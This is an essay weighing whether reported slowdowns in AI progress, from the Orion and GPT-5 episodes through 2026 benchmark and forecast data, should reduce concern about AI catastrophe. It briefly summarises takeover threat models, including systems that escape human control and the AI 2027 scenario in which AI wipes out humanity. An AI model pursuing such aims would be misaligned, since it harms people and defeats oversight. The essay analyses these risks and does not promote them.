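# Whether slower perceived AI progress should lower concern about AI catastrophe

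## The claim that stalled progress discredits warnings of AI catastrophe

Since 2023, several prominent researchers have warned that artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, meaning human extinction, a permanent loss of human control, or mass death through AI or its misuse. In late 2024 and again in August 2025, many people in the press and in government came to believe that AI progress had slowed. Some of them concluded that the warnings had been wrong. Whether that conclusion follows depends partly on facts about AI and partly on how evidence bears on a forecast, and the question applies even if progress never really slowed.

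"Safety advocates" here means people who warn of AI catastrophe, and "critics" means those who think the warnings are mistaken or overblown. Critics often call safety advocates "doomers", a word many safety advocates would not choose for themselves.

The warning is mainly about AI that does not exist yet. In *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, published in his newsletter Obsolete, the journalist Garrison Lovely sums up the belief that AI "could get so good it could be bad". Safety advocates fear that, without more regulation, the industry will rush toward systems it cannot control. They expect the danger to grow as AI becomes more capable. People can supervise a program that makes frequent mistakes and cannot act for long on its own, because they can notice the errors and switch it off. A system that could plan, write software and persuade better than any human expert would be much harder to correct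 if it pursued something its makers did not intend.

Slow progress could still lead to catastrophic misuse. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* gives the example of a freely downloadable model that could guide somebody through every step of starting a pandemic. A model that helps only marginally with biology couldn't do this, but a long run of marginal improvements may produce one that could. Some safety advocates also expect abilities to jump once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, this process could compress years of progress into months or less.

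Safety advocates commonly expect uncontrollable systems to follow artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that can do roughly whatever people can do intellectually. Definitions vary, however, and *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) lists several. The computer scientists who popularised the term in the early 2000s meant a system that could "reliably perform any cognitive task that a competent human can". Other researchers want AI to match any human expert at every task. The charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, says AGI must outperform humans "at most economically valuable work", a standard that depends on the labour market as much as on intelligence. These differences matter when somebody announces that AGI has failed to appear, because a system could meet one definition years before it met another.

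A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level. Careful forecasters spread their probability over many dates. Someone who gives even odds of AGI by 2032 thinks it is equally likely not to arrive by then, and an uneventful 2027 would not by itself prove that person wrong.

### Two disappointments

By late 2024, AI companies had relied for years on scaling laws, the observation that language models improve predictably as developers make them larger and train them on more data with more computing power. That November, the news site The Information reported on Orion, the model OpenAI was preparing as its next flagship. Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* relays that OpenAI employees who had used or tested Orion found that it improved on earlier models by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and that it was perhaps no better at coding.

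Other reports followed within days. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early advocate of scaling, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training had plateaued. (Pre-training is the stage in which a model learns patterns from a vast amount of unlabelled data.) Hu and Tong (2024), in *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI*, also reported delays at several laboratories and described the companies' new approach of giving models more computing power while they answer. A Bloomberg story, available through NDTV as *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Are Struggling to Build More Advanced AI*, described similar problems at all three companies. It reported that Google's next Gemini model was falling short of internal hopes and that the timetable for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus had slipped.

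Seetharaman (2024) reported in the *Wall Street Journal* on 20 December, in *The Next Great Leap in AI Is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive*, that the Orion project, now known as GPT-5, was late. According to the summary in PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s GPT-5 Model Reportedly Behind Schedule With Uncertain Future*, Microsoft had expected the model by mid-2024, and there might not be enough data in the world to make it smart enough.

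Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University who had warned since 2022 that AI progress would halt, declared that AI had "hit a wall". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted that "there is no wall". Booth (2024), in *Has AI Progress Really Slowed Down?*, reported both remarks and left open whether an apparent slowdown would push AI safety off the political agenda. Alarm had risen when progress seemed fast. After the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, more than 30,000 people signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in the training of larger systems. Platformer had already offered a more hopeful interpretation of a slowdown, that a roadblock "means more time to bring systems into alignment with human values", but added that this might be wishful thinking.

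OpenAI released GPT-5 in early August 2025. Altman had promised that using it would be like talking to an expert with a doctorate. Users soon found that the model counted three b's in "blueberry" and described a five-legged zebra in a photograph as an optical illusion. OpenAI had also cut off access to its older models, and it restored GPT-4o to paying customers only after thousands of people signed a petition. Much of the anger was therefore about the launch rather than the model's abilities. GPT-5 set records on standard tests, but the *Financial Times* asked whether AI was "hitting a wall", and *New Scientist* and the *New Yorker* ran similar pieces.

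Signatories of the 2023 letter wrote of "ever more powerful digital minds" that nobody could reliably control. CTech's *AI plateau?* (2025) argued that GPT-5 was no such mind, so their fears had "turned out to be misplaced". But the signatories objected to a race toward increasingly powerful systems, and one weak model does not show how powerful later systems will be.

Two days after the launch, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, posted that "Doomer narratives were wrong". His main reason was that several companies were competing closely and none had pulled far ahead, according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*. Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, focused on timing, writing that the "notion of imminent AGI" had been "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong".

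Whether Krishnan's claim holds depends mostly on what he means by "imminent". In *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2025) grants that the claim is reasonable if the word means within six months, or perhaps a year, because GPT-5 did reveal something about what OpenAI was preparing. If it means within years rather than decades, one underwhelming model cannot prove that AGI is not imminent. Krishnan said he would set out his reasons separately, but when Mowshowitz wrote, GPT-5 was the only evidence he had seen Krishnan offer. Marcus's forecast also fits poorly with the stronger claim that AGI is not coming within years. He told readers of the *New York Times* that AGI by 2027 now seemed remote, but by Mowshowitz's account he expects it in roughly 8 to 15 years, within the careers of many current officials.

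The mood may have influenced policy, though there is little evidence that it did. *Obsolete* notes that soon after Sacks's post, Trump reversed an earlier block and allowed the chipmaker Nvidia to sell its H20 chips to China, but the timing does not show that one caused the other. More directly, a think-tank researcher told the *Financial Times* that the administration's push to spread American AI abroad probably reflected a changed belief about how likely a sudden leap to AGI was.

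### What safety advocates said afterwards

Lovely, writing for *MIT Technology Review* in December 2025, asked 20 people who study or advocate AI safety and governance whether the year's setbacks had changed their views. They included Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, former OpenAI board member Helen Toner, and Berkeley professor Stuart Russell. The magazine published edited versions of some of the conversations.

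Most of the people Lovely spoke with said their timelines to dangerous systems had lengthened slightly over the past year, but none of those he quotes had given up the warning. "Thank God we have more time," said the AI researcher Jeffrey Ladish. Russell told Lovely the case "isn't about imminence". Toner compared the recent change with a much larger one. People in the field long expected AGI to be many decades away, and most now expect it within a few years to 20 years, so a slip of a year or two is small by comparison.

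Lovely interviewed some of the movement's biggest names, and anyone who had stopped worrying was unlikely to have been among them by the end of 2025. The interviews therefore cannot show how many people had quietly dropped the warning, or whether it is correct. They do show that leading safety advocates had changed their timelines but were still alarmed. Sympathetic readers will consider this consistent, while others will suspect that no news could change the advocates' minds.

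By the autumn of 2026, the general impression had reversed. On 5 November METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reported that development at Anthropic was running very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes, however, that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Federal policy had already shifted in June, when Trump signed an order that let the government review powerful new models before release. The Spokesman-Review's *Top Trump artificial intelligence adviser to leave the White House* announced Krishnan's departure the same month.

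In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball describes the idea that AI could destroy humanity as a story the AI industry has imposed.

### Three meanings of "concern"

Whether safety advocates were justified in staying alarmed after pushing back their timelines depends on what "concern" means, and people use the word for at least three different things.

Dated risk is the probability of an AI catastrophe before a stated year. Mother Jones quotes Paul Christiano, a safety researcher and OpenAI board member, on dated risk in late 2026, when he saw a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people.

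Total risk is the probability of an AI catastrophe over a whole period, which is this century unless stated otherwise. Christiano came closer to describing total risk when he told a lecture audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) reports the remark, which includes no year.

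Urgency is a judgement about how soon and how strongly to act. It depends on probabilities, but also on how long the preparations take and what they cost.

Total risk is the chance of catastrophe before a given date, such as 2030 (the dated risk), plus the chance that the first catastrophe comes between that date and the end of the century. If news lowers the risk before 2030 by five percentage points and raises the risk in the later years by the same amount, dated risk falls but total risk stays the same. If the news instead shows that AI will never become dangerous, both fall.

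Similarly, suppose a doctor tells a patient that an untreated tumour will probably kill her in about a year, and a new scan then suggests five years. Her chance of dying within twelve months might drop from 50 per cent to 5, while her chance of eventually dying of the tumour if nobody treats it might stay at 90. She still has good reason to arrange treatment, but she now has time to get a second opinion and need not accept the first experimental drug on offer.

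It would be odd for her to conclude that she is well. She could conclude it if the scan had revealed a harmless cyst, but then the doctor would have changed the diagnosis and not merely the prognosis. A good deal of the quarrel over GPT-5 comes down to which of these the disappointment resembled. (A patient whose doctor keeps changing the date may also start to wonder about the doctor.)

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher quoted by Mowshowitz, thinks that moderate changes in timelines alter little about what to do. He says that a median forecast of 15 years to AGI instead of 6 "doesn't make that big of a difference", but that strategy should change substantially if the chance of AI fully automating AI research within three years rises from 20 to 50 per cent. On his view, then, urgency depends mostly on the chance of very early dates, and a disappointing model matters to the extent that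 it lowers that chance. Toner sets a looser threshold, telling Lovely that if AGI were possible at any time in the next 30 years, a lot of people should be working on it.

Christopher Symons, chief AI scientist at the health company Lirio, complained to Goldman that promoters of AGI "draw resources away from more concrete applications" that could benefit society now. The same complaint applies to work on preventing a distant danger, because money and attention spent on it are not available for nearer problems. The further off the danger is, the more likely early preparations are to suit the wrong kind of system. One can therefore accept that a slowdown leaves total risk unchanged and still think that it justifies doing somewhat less this year.

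Critics argue that warnings of AI catastrophe relied on rapid progress toward AGI, and that they have lost their credibility because this progress has stalled. Safety advocates reply that the danger depends on what AI eventually becomes able to do, not on how much it improved this year. They add that a slowdown is a reason for relief, because it gives people more time to prepare, but not a reason to drop the subject.

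## Whether a perceived slowdown is evidence of a real one

The critics' argument starts with the claim that AI progress stalled, first in late 2024 and again in the summer of 2025. Many people had that impression, and it lasted. Fortune's *Silicon Valley's tone-deaf take on the AI backlash will matter in 2026* (2025) still described critics and everyday users who thought either that progress had stopped or that the technology mostly produced slop. Such a common belief is some evidence of a real slowdown, but people base it on the products they use and the headlines they read, and neither is a good guide to what the best systems can do.

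Progress can also stall in one respect and continue in another. Developers might gain less and less from making models bigger while finding other ways to improve them. Or models might keep improving on difficult tests, but the improvements might do very little for most users.

### Why users may not notice progress

Most users ask ordinary questions. Jeffrey Ladish gives the example of asking a chatbot why the sky is blue. Models have answered that well for years, so someone who asks a new model will see no change, even if it is much better at organic chemistry.

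Lovely (2025), in *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible*, an essay for TIME, argues that few people noticed recent progress because few do graduate-level science or repair other people's code. In June 2023 the best model did barely better than chance on the hardest questions in a doctoral-level science test, whose writers had chosen problems that a web search would not solve. In September 2024 OpenAI's o1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length before answering, beat human experts on the test. Three months later its successor, o3, raised the score by another 10 per cent. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether an AI system can fix real faults in open-source software, the top score rose from 4.4 per cent to roughly 72 within about a year.

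However, anyone could see that chatbots still miscounted the letters in "strawberry", and the press reported little of the progress that was harder to see. According to Obsolete's *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?*, most big news sites ignored the announcement of o3 on 20 December 2024, and the next day several ran headlines suggesting that AI was slowing down. Lovely, who had written in June 2024 that AI had made only marginal gains since GPT-4, said in the article that he had been wrong.

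The test scores he cites show that models improved in areas where most people do not look. He also suggested that AI was already speeding up scientific research, but his evidence for this was weaker because he relied on a paper about materials scientists that MIT later disowned. TIME removed the reference.

In *Is AI progress slowing down?*, published by Vox in December 2024, Piper thought that dislike of AI also made people too ready to believe that the technology was all hype. AI had filled image searches with junk and made take-home essays nearly impossible to assign, and she found much of the resentment fair. She pointed out that OpenAI announced better models two weeks after the reports of its difficulties, but admitted that nobody could easily tell how much of the improvement came from size, so the reports might still have been accurate. Her main point was that existing systems could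 already do a great deal of valuable work that nobody had yet organised. That is a good reason to expect economic disruption, but not a reason to expect the far more capable systems that safety advocates fear.

Users also judge a release against its advertising. According to Futurism, Altman said in February 2025 that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would be similar to the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (Krietzberg, 2025) quotes a researcher who called the model a disappointment "relative to what people were expecting". Karpf's *GPT5 and the end of naive AI futurism* compares it to Apple's Vision Pro headset, which was very impressive next to Meta's rival product but a huge disappointment after a year of promises.

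High expectations may have contributed to the first round of gloom as well. Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI development, told Booth that people he spoke to at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 had expected AI to be able to write a doctoral thesis by then. An employee with that expectation could honestly report that a new model was a let-down, even if it was much better than the previous one.

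GPT-4 seemed like a bigger advance than GPT-5 partly because people compared it with older technology. According to Obsolete, ChatGPT ran on technology that was nearly a year old when it launched in late 2022, so people who moved to GPT-4 a few months later experienced more than a year of development at once. People who tried GPT-5 compared it with rival models that were only weeks or months old. Between February 2024 and the summer of 2026, the lead on Epoch's main index of AI ability changed 17 times, and a typical leader lasted about seven weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* adds that the jumps have become more frequent but smaller. Model names also affected how people saw progress. Wildeford, in *GPT-5*, thinks that o1 and o3 did shock the world after GPT-4, and that if OpenAI had called o3 "GPT-5", the name might have seemed deserved.

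People can also overestimate progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model called r1, and many people panicked that China had caught up. In *GPT-5*, Zvi Mowshowitz considers r1 a good but ordinary model, substantially behind the best, and attributes the panic to a misleading figure for its cost, a pleasant app and lucky timing. He calls GPT-5 the reverse case, a model that people underrated. If he is right, public reaction to a launch is poor evidence about the pace of AI progress.

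### What the measurements show

Scores on benchmarks (standard tests for comparing AI models) can also make progress look slower than it is. *New Scientist* reported that on many benchmarks GPT-5 had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. When Obsolete asked which benchmarks, the reporter named two. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, GPT-3 scored 44 per cent, GPT-4 scored 86, and GPT-5 scored only a few points higher. GPT-5 could not have matched GPT-4's 42-point gain, because only 14 points were left. On HumanEval, a programming test, the three models scored 0, 67 and 93.4 per cent. GPT-5's gain was again smaller in points, but it failed only about a fifth as many problems as GPT-4 did, which is a substantial improvement.

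The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 37 benchmarks into one scale, so that harder tests can still separate the best models once those models have mastered the easy ones. The units are arbitrary. Epoch gives GPT-5 a score of 150 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, 130.

| Model | Released | Score on the index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 122 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 |
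| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 |

The first and last figures come from Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data. Epoch recalculates the whole index as it adds models and tests, which can shift old scores by a few points, so small differences between scores mean little.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the start of a 90 per cent acceleration to April 2024, seven months before the first claim of a stall, in the stories about Orion. The slow period came earlier, when GPT-4 led the index for about a year until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. As of mid-2026, no later model had led for much more than three months. People who felt in late 2024 that chatbots had hardly improved since GPT-4 may have formed that impression during the slow period and kept it after progress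 sped up.

Many of them were also still using older models that don't reason. According to Epoch AI, the best score overall has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. The best score among models that don't reason has risen by only 6 points a year, so people who kept using them saw less than half of the progress.

The second claim is easier to check. Bengio maintained that GPT-5 was on trend, and *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress* agrees. The small reasoning model o1-mini scored about 137 in September 2024. At 14 points a year, the best model should have reached roughly 149 by August 2025, and GPT-5 scored 150. This match is somewhat weaker evidence than it appears, because Epoch fitted its trend to a period that includes GPT-5. However, o3 had already scored 147 in April 2025, and the three-point gap is close to the index's margin of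 error. A customer who switched from o3 to GPT-5 could reasonably find it unexciting, even though it was a very large improvement over GPT-4.

Progress then sped up. The best score rose by about 24 points in the 15 months after GPT-5, compared with 21 points in the 21 months between GPT-4 and o1. Part of the recent rise came in a single jump in November 2026. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) records that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new models within ten days that month. It is too early to tell whether the jump is the start of a faster rise.

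To measure AI progress, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in programming, and estimates the length of task that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate. This "time horizon" was nine seconds for GPT-3, five minutes for GPT-4, and two hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. Obsolete observes that the horizon grew by a slightly smaller factor from GPT-4 to GPT-5 than from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which suggests a relative slowdown. But the later step also took less time, 29 months instead of 34, so the horizon's doubling time fell from about 6.7 months to about 6.1. On these figures, the pace rose slightly.

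A system that fails half the time would be useless in many jobs, and a long horizon in programming may not carry over to other work. METR's tasks have also become too easy. In May 2026 METR warned that it could not reliably use them to measure horizons longer than 16 hours, so its horizon estimates are much less informative about the newest models.

Scores on FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, illustrate the speed of progress. The best score on the original set rose from 2 to 25 per cent within months in late 2024. Epoch AI added a harder set, Tier 4, in 2025. Its *GPT-5 mini* reports that the small version of GPT-5 solved 12 per cent of Tier 4, and that a Google model from June 2025 solved none. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claimed 98 per cent in September 2026, and Epoch now lists a best score of 100. Tier 4 therefore went from nearly impossible to useless for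 measuring further progress in little more than a year, starting around the time of the headlines about a wall. Scores on it can no longer rise, but that will not mean that progress in mathematics has stopped.

### What the critics got right about scaling

The reports of November 2024 were about pre-training, and the critics had a good case about that. In their account, which Newport gives in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, companies kept scaling up their models after GPT-4, but the gains diminished. The companies then turned to post-training, in which developers refine an already trained model for particular kinds of task, and the improvements became narrower.

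The largest training runs of the next year support the part about diminishing gains. *AI in 2025*, a review of that year, lists GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 4 among the very large runs that had less effect than earlier ones. Models with apparently smaller pre-training runs and better post-training outperformed them, and OpenAI soon withdrew GPT-4.5 from its paid service for software developers. Cost was also a concern for Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher quoted in *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?* He doubted that anyone would train models costing hundreds of billions of dollars and said that "at some point, the scaling paradigm breaks down".

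But nobody had really repeated the increase in computing power that produced GPT-4. Sevilla told Booth that OpenAI had used about 100 times as much for GPT-4 as for GPT-3, and that another step of that size might require a million specialised chips, more than any known cluster contained in 2024. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* argues that OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model, which took less computing power, because it faced pressure from rivals and had little time. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* adds that companies lacked the computing power to enlarge pre-training while also running experiments and serving customers, and that this shortage was beginning to ease. On this account, which *AI in 2025* shares, developers stopped enlarging pre-training because they had found an easier way to improve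 their models, not because larger pre-training runs had stopped working.

OpenAI has since credited GPT-6 Astra partly to pre-training. In November 2026 it also published a history of its base models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that perplexity has improved over time. OpenAI has a commercial interest in showing this improvement, but the history is a kind of direct evidence that nobody outside the laboratories had in 2024.

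The sceptics Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor gave the best analysis of the quarrel at the time in *Is AI progress slowing down?* (December 2024). They said they had long expected trouble, because GPT-4 and its peers had already used most of the readily available text. But they thought it premature to conclude that scaling had stopped working until developers had tried and failed with new ideas, such as training on video. They also noted that a company might hold back a large model because it had hit technical faults, thought the model too unimpressive to release, or was still trying to refine it.

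Some critics were scathing about relying on insiders to judge AI progress. Sutskever had good reason to praise scaling when OpenAI needed to raise money, and to doubt it once he was running a smaller company with far fewer chips. The critics also estimated that access to unreleased models puts insiders at most a few months ahead of everyone else. People should therefore be as cautious about insiders who say progress has stalled as about those who say superintelligence is near.

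Narayanan and his colleagues expected reasoning models to bring rapid but uneven gains in the short term. These models do best when a computer or a person can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Compared with earlier models, o1 had improved greatly in mathematics and physics, less in biology and hardly at all in English. But if a program keeps generating solutions until a checker approves one, a slightly faulty checker will eventually approve a wrong one. In many realistic coding tests, the results began to decline after about 10 attempts.

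The forecast of unevenness has held up well. In the same newsletter of November 2026, Mowshowitz reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge have proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, and that AI remains "remarkably bad" at writing. Narayanan and his colleagues also wondered whether reasoning methods would soon stop producing gains, as training AI on video games had after an earlier wave of enthusiasm. Two years of rapid gains are evidence against that, but they do not show how long the gains will last.

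### Better scores and modest results

Critics can argue instead that test scores exaggerate how useful AI is. Narayanan and colleagues call the link between ability and usefulness "extremely weak". One cause is unreliability. A food delivery app that works 80 per cent of the time can deliver dinner, but nobody would keep using it. Good products also take time to build. Engineers had settled most of the technology behind the web by the mid-1990s, but making full use of it took another one or two decades. Customers and employers then need more time to change their habits.

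Research on programmers, who have taken to AI faster than almost anyone, supports this. Obsolete describes two METR experiments from 2025. In one, AI tools appeared to slow programmers down even though the programmers thought the tools were helping. In the other, AI-written code that passed automated tests still needed a lot of work to be usable. The tools have improved since then, but a gap remains. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. Writing code is one step in making software, and people still have to decide what to build and check that it works.

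In September 2026, the writer Ramez Naam read OpenAI's own results on real research tasks as flat while the best scores on Epoch AI's index were still climbing, a more troubling observation for those who rely on benchmarks. This is one person's interpretation of one company's tests, but it fits with a weakness that Epoch reported that summer. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a test built on a complex board game, in which AI systems struggled to learn from their own experience. Research depends heavily on learning from failed attempts, and a model could do very well on separate exam questions without being able to do that.

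*AI in 2025* judges that progress was slower in 2025 than in 2024, which it calls an "insanely fast" year. It also advises readers not to take benchmark trends too seriously, even clever combinations of them, because developers are under such pressure to score well. Epoch's index is one such combination. If developers tune their models to exam-like problems in general, scores on most of its 37 benchmarks could rise together, and the index would overstate improvement on other kinds of tasks.

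Reactions to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November 2026, show that people can find a more capable model worse to use. Willison (2026) describes mixed opinions and quotes a tester who asked the model to make a new video game level. It worked for two hours, then stopped to ask which of two internal video files it should use, which the tester had no way of knowing. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, concluded that the model was smart but had become less useful in many ways, and he mostly kept using an older model from Anthropic.

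The talk of a slowdown was partly true, but what was true in it mostly did not support the critics' case. The best systems advanced slowly between the spring of 2023 and early 2024, before the headlines appeared. Pre-training brought disappointing returns in 2024 and for much of 2025, but other methods more than made up for them. In 2026, AI still adds less to finished work than its scores suggest. Critics can fairly say that AI has changed the world less than its makers promised, but the warnings were about ability, which was still growing in November 2024 and August 2025 on the broad measures available.

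## What missed dates say about the people who warn

Critics also argue that safety advocates' warnings deserve less trust because the advocates named a date for dangerous AI and the world is not on course to meet it. This argument does not require progress to have stalled. People rightly judge weather forecasters and investment advisers this way. Judging safety advocates fairly by the same method requires knowing which dates they gave and how confident they were.

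### What AI 2027 predicted

The best-known date comes from *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a story about a company whose AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027 the agents become good enough at programming to speed up AI research. They pass human level around the middle of that year and reach superintelligence, meaning ability far beyond the best human experts, by early 2028. In one ending AI wipes out humanity, and in the other people slow AI development in time to prevent that. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher who runs a small forecasting group, the AI Futures Project.

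In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that things were going "somewhat slower" than in the AI 2027 scenario, and that his own estimate was now around 2030. Marcus had called the scenario "a work of fiction, not a work of science" when it came out, and in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* he took Kokotajlo's update as vindication. In January 2026 eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* described the authors as "backpedaling".

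But 2027 was the authors' modal year, the single year they thought most likely for AGI to arrive, and they had not claimed that it would probably arrive then. A median is the date by which a forecaster gives the event an even chance of having happened, and it can fall years after the mode. Suppose someone gives AGI a 10 per cent chance of arriving in 2026, 18 per cent in 2027, 14 in 2028, 11 in 2029 and 8 in 2030, and spreads the other 39 per cent over later dates and "never". Her most likely year is 2027, but her median is in 2029, when the running total passes 50 per cent. She also gives a 72 per cent chance that 2027 will end without AGI.

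A scenario is an even weaker claim, because a detailed story comes true only if every detail does. *Introducing AI 2027*, the launch post on co-author Scott Alexander's blog, suggested treating the scenario as an "80th percentile fast scenario", or faster than about four in five of the futures the team thought possible. Kokotajlo's median at the time was 2028, and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031.

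Readers could easily miss that 2027 was a modal year and not a median, because *AI 2027* has the year in its title and had no note about modes and medians until November 2025. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* acknowledges that the group had not reported its old medians prominently, but says newspapers wrongly compared the old modal year with a different kind of figure from a new model. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*, for example, reported a delay of about three years. The comparison was faulty, but the size of the delay was about right, since Kokotajlo's median moved later by about two and a half years between April 2025 and January 2026, and Lifland's by three and a half.

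### How the dates moved

The AI Futures Project has published both men's medians going back years. For the recent forecasts, AGI means AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. The April 2026 dates are approximate and come from *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), which moved both medians earlier by about a year and a half.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
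|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2033 |

In early 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) checked the group's own story against events and estimated that the world had moved at roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace on its quantitative predictions. The story predicted a score of 85 per cent on the software test SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, and the best model scored 74.5. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion several months later than predicted, but its annualised revenue of about $20 billion was slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. If the 65 per cent pace continued, the climb to superintelligence that fills 2027 in the story would run from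 late 2027 to mid-2029. The group expected it a little later than that, because it thought growth in computing power and staff would slow.

The forecasters graded themselves, and the result depends on the method. Averaging the individual predictions, rather than groups of them, gives 75 per cent instead of 65. They preferred the lower figure because 7 of the 15 individual predictions were about computing power. On METR's time horizons, AI was slightly ahead of a typical path from their 2025 model but moved at only two-thirds of the pace shown in their published graph, which contained an error. They judged most of their descriptive predictions to be on pace, though they admit that one was easy because it was already true when they wrote it. They also overestimated the leading company's advantage, which is three to nine months in their story but, by their estimate, two months or less in reality.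 Sacks had emphasized this close competition after GPT-5.

During 2026 the forecasts moved earlier again. The April revision followed several months in which AI had improved at programming faster than the forecasters expected. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the timelines slightly. After METR published its report on the speed-up at Anthropic, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) responded that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. The term means AI so good at AI research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The update also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. It calculated that AI was already speeding up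 progress by a factor of 1.7, which put the world five months ahead of *AI 2027* on that measure.

Others doubt that so much has changed. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI studied its own research, with richer data than the Anthropic report had, and found only a small increase in the rate of progress on a similar measure. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of real tasks AI can complete inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than the scenario implies. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that METR's evidence is about automating AI research, which might not lead quickly to AI that outperforms people at everything else. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under half and worries that some people are overreacting.

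In November 2025, critics could fairly say that the world was behind the scenario. A year later, that claim is in dispute. No one has missed the date yet, because 2027 has not begun.

### Who gave short timelines

David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Montreal whom Lovely also interviewed, complained that people ascribe short timelines to safety advocates who never held them. He has a point, since even Lifland, who helped write the most famous short-timeline document, gave AGI only even odds by 2031. Some advocates argued against early dates. When Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance at around 6 per cent. If powerful AI hasn't arrived by then, the better forecast will have come from Redwood, an AI safety organisation.

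Still, some people do hold the views that critics attack. In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a writer at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction, agreed that everyone might well be dead or as good as dead within six years, and thought 2028 the most likely year for humans to lose control. Karpf quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 claim that expecting AGI by 2027 "just requires believing in straight lines on a graph". A few uneventful years should damage these two writers' credibility more than Lifland's.

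### How much a miss should cost

How much a missed date should lower trust in a forecaster depends on the probability she gave. Suppose a reader thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be reliable or an alarmist. Events she gives a 20 per cent chance happen 20 per cent of the time if she is reliable, but only 5 per cent of the time if she is an alarmist. She gives AGI a 20 per cent chance of arriving by a certain year, and the year passes without it. A reliable forecaster would miss like this 80 per cent of the time and an alarmist 95 per cent of the time, so the reader's confidence that she is reliable should fall from 50 per cent to 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.95), or about 46 per cent.

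If she had said 90 per cent, the miss would damage her credibility far more. A reliable forecaster would miss 10 per cent of the time, while an alarmist whose predictions still come true a quarter as often as she says would miss 77.5 per cent. The reader's confidence that she is reliable should fall to about 11 per cent.

Small misses also add up. If five separate 20 per cent forecasts all failed, the reader's confidence would fall from 50 per cent to about 30. A critic is therefore sensible to keep a list of failed predictions, provided he also records the probabilities and the successes.

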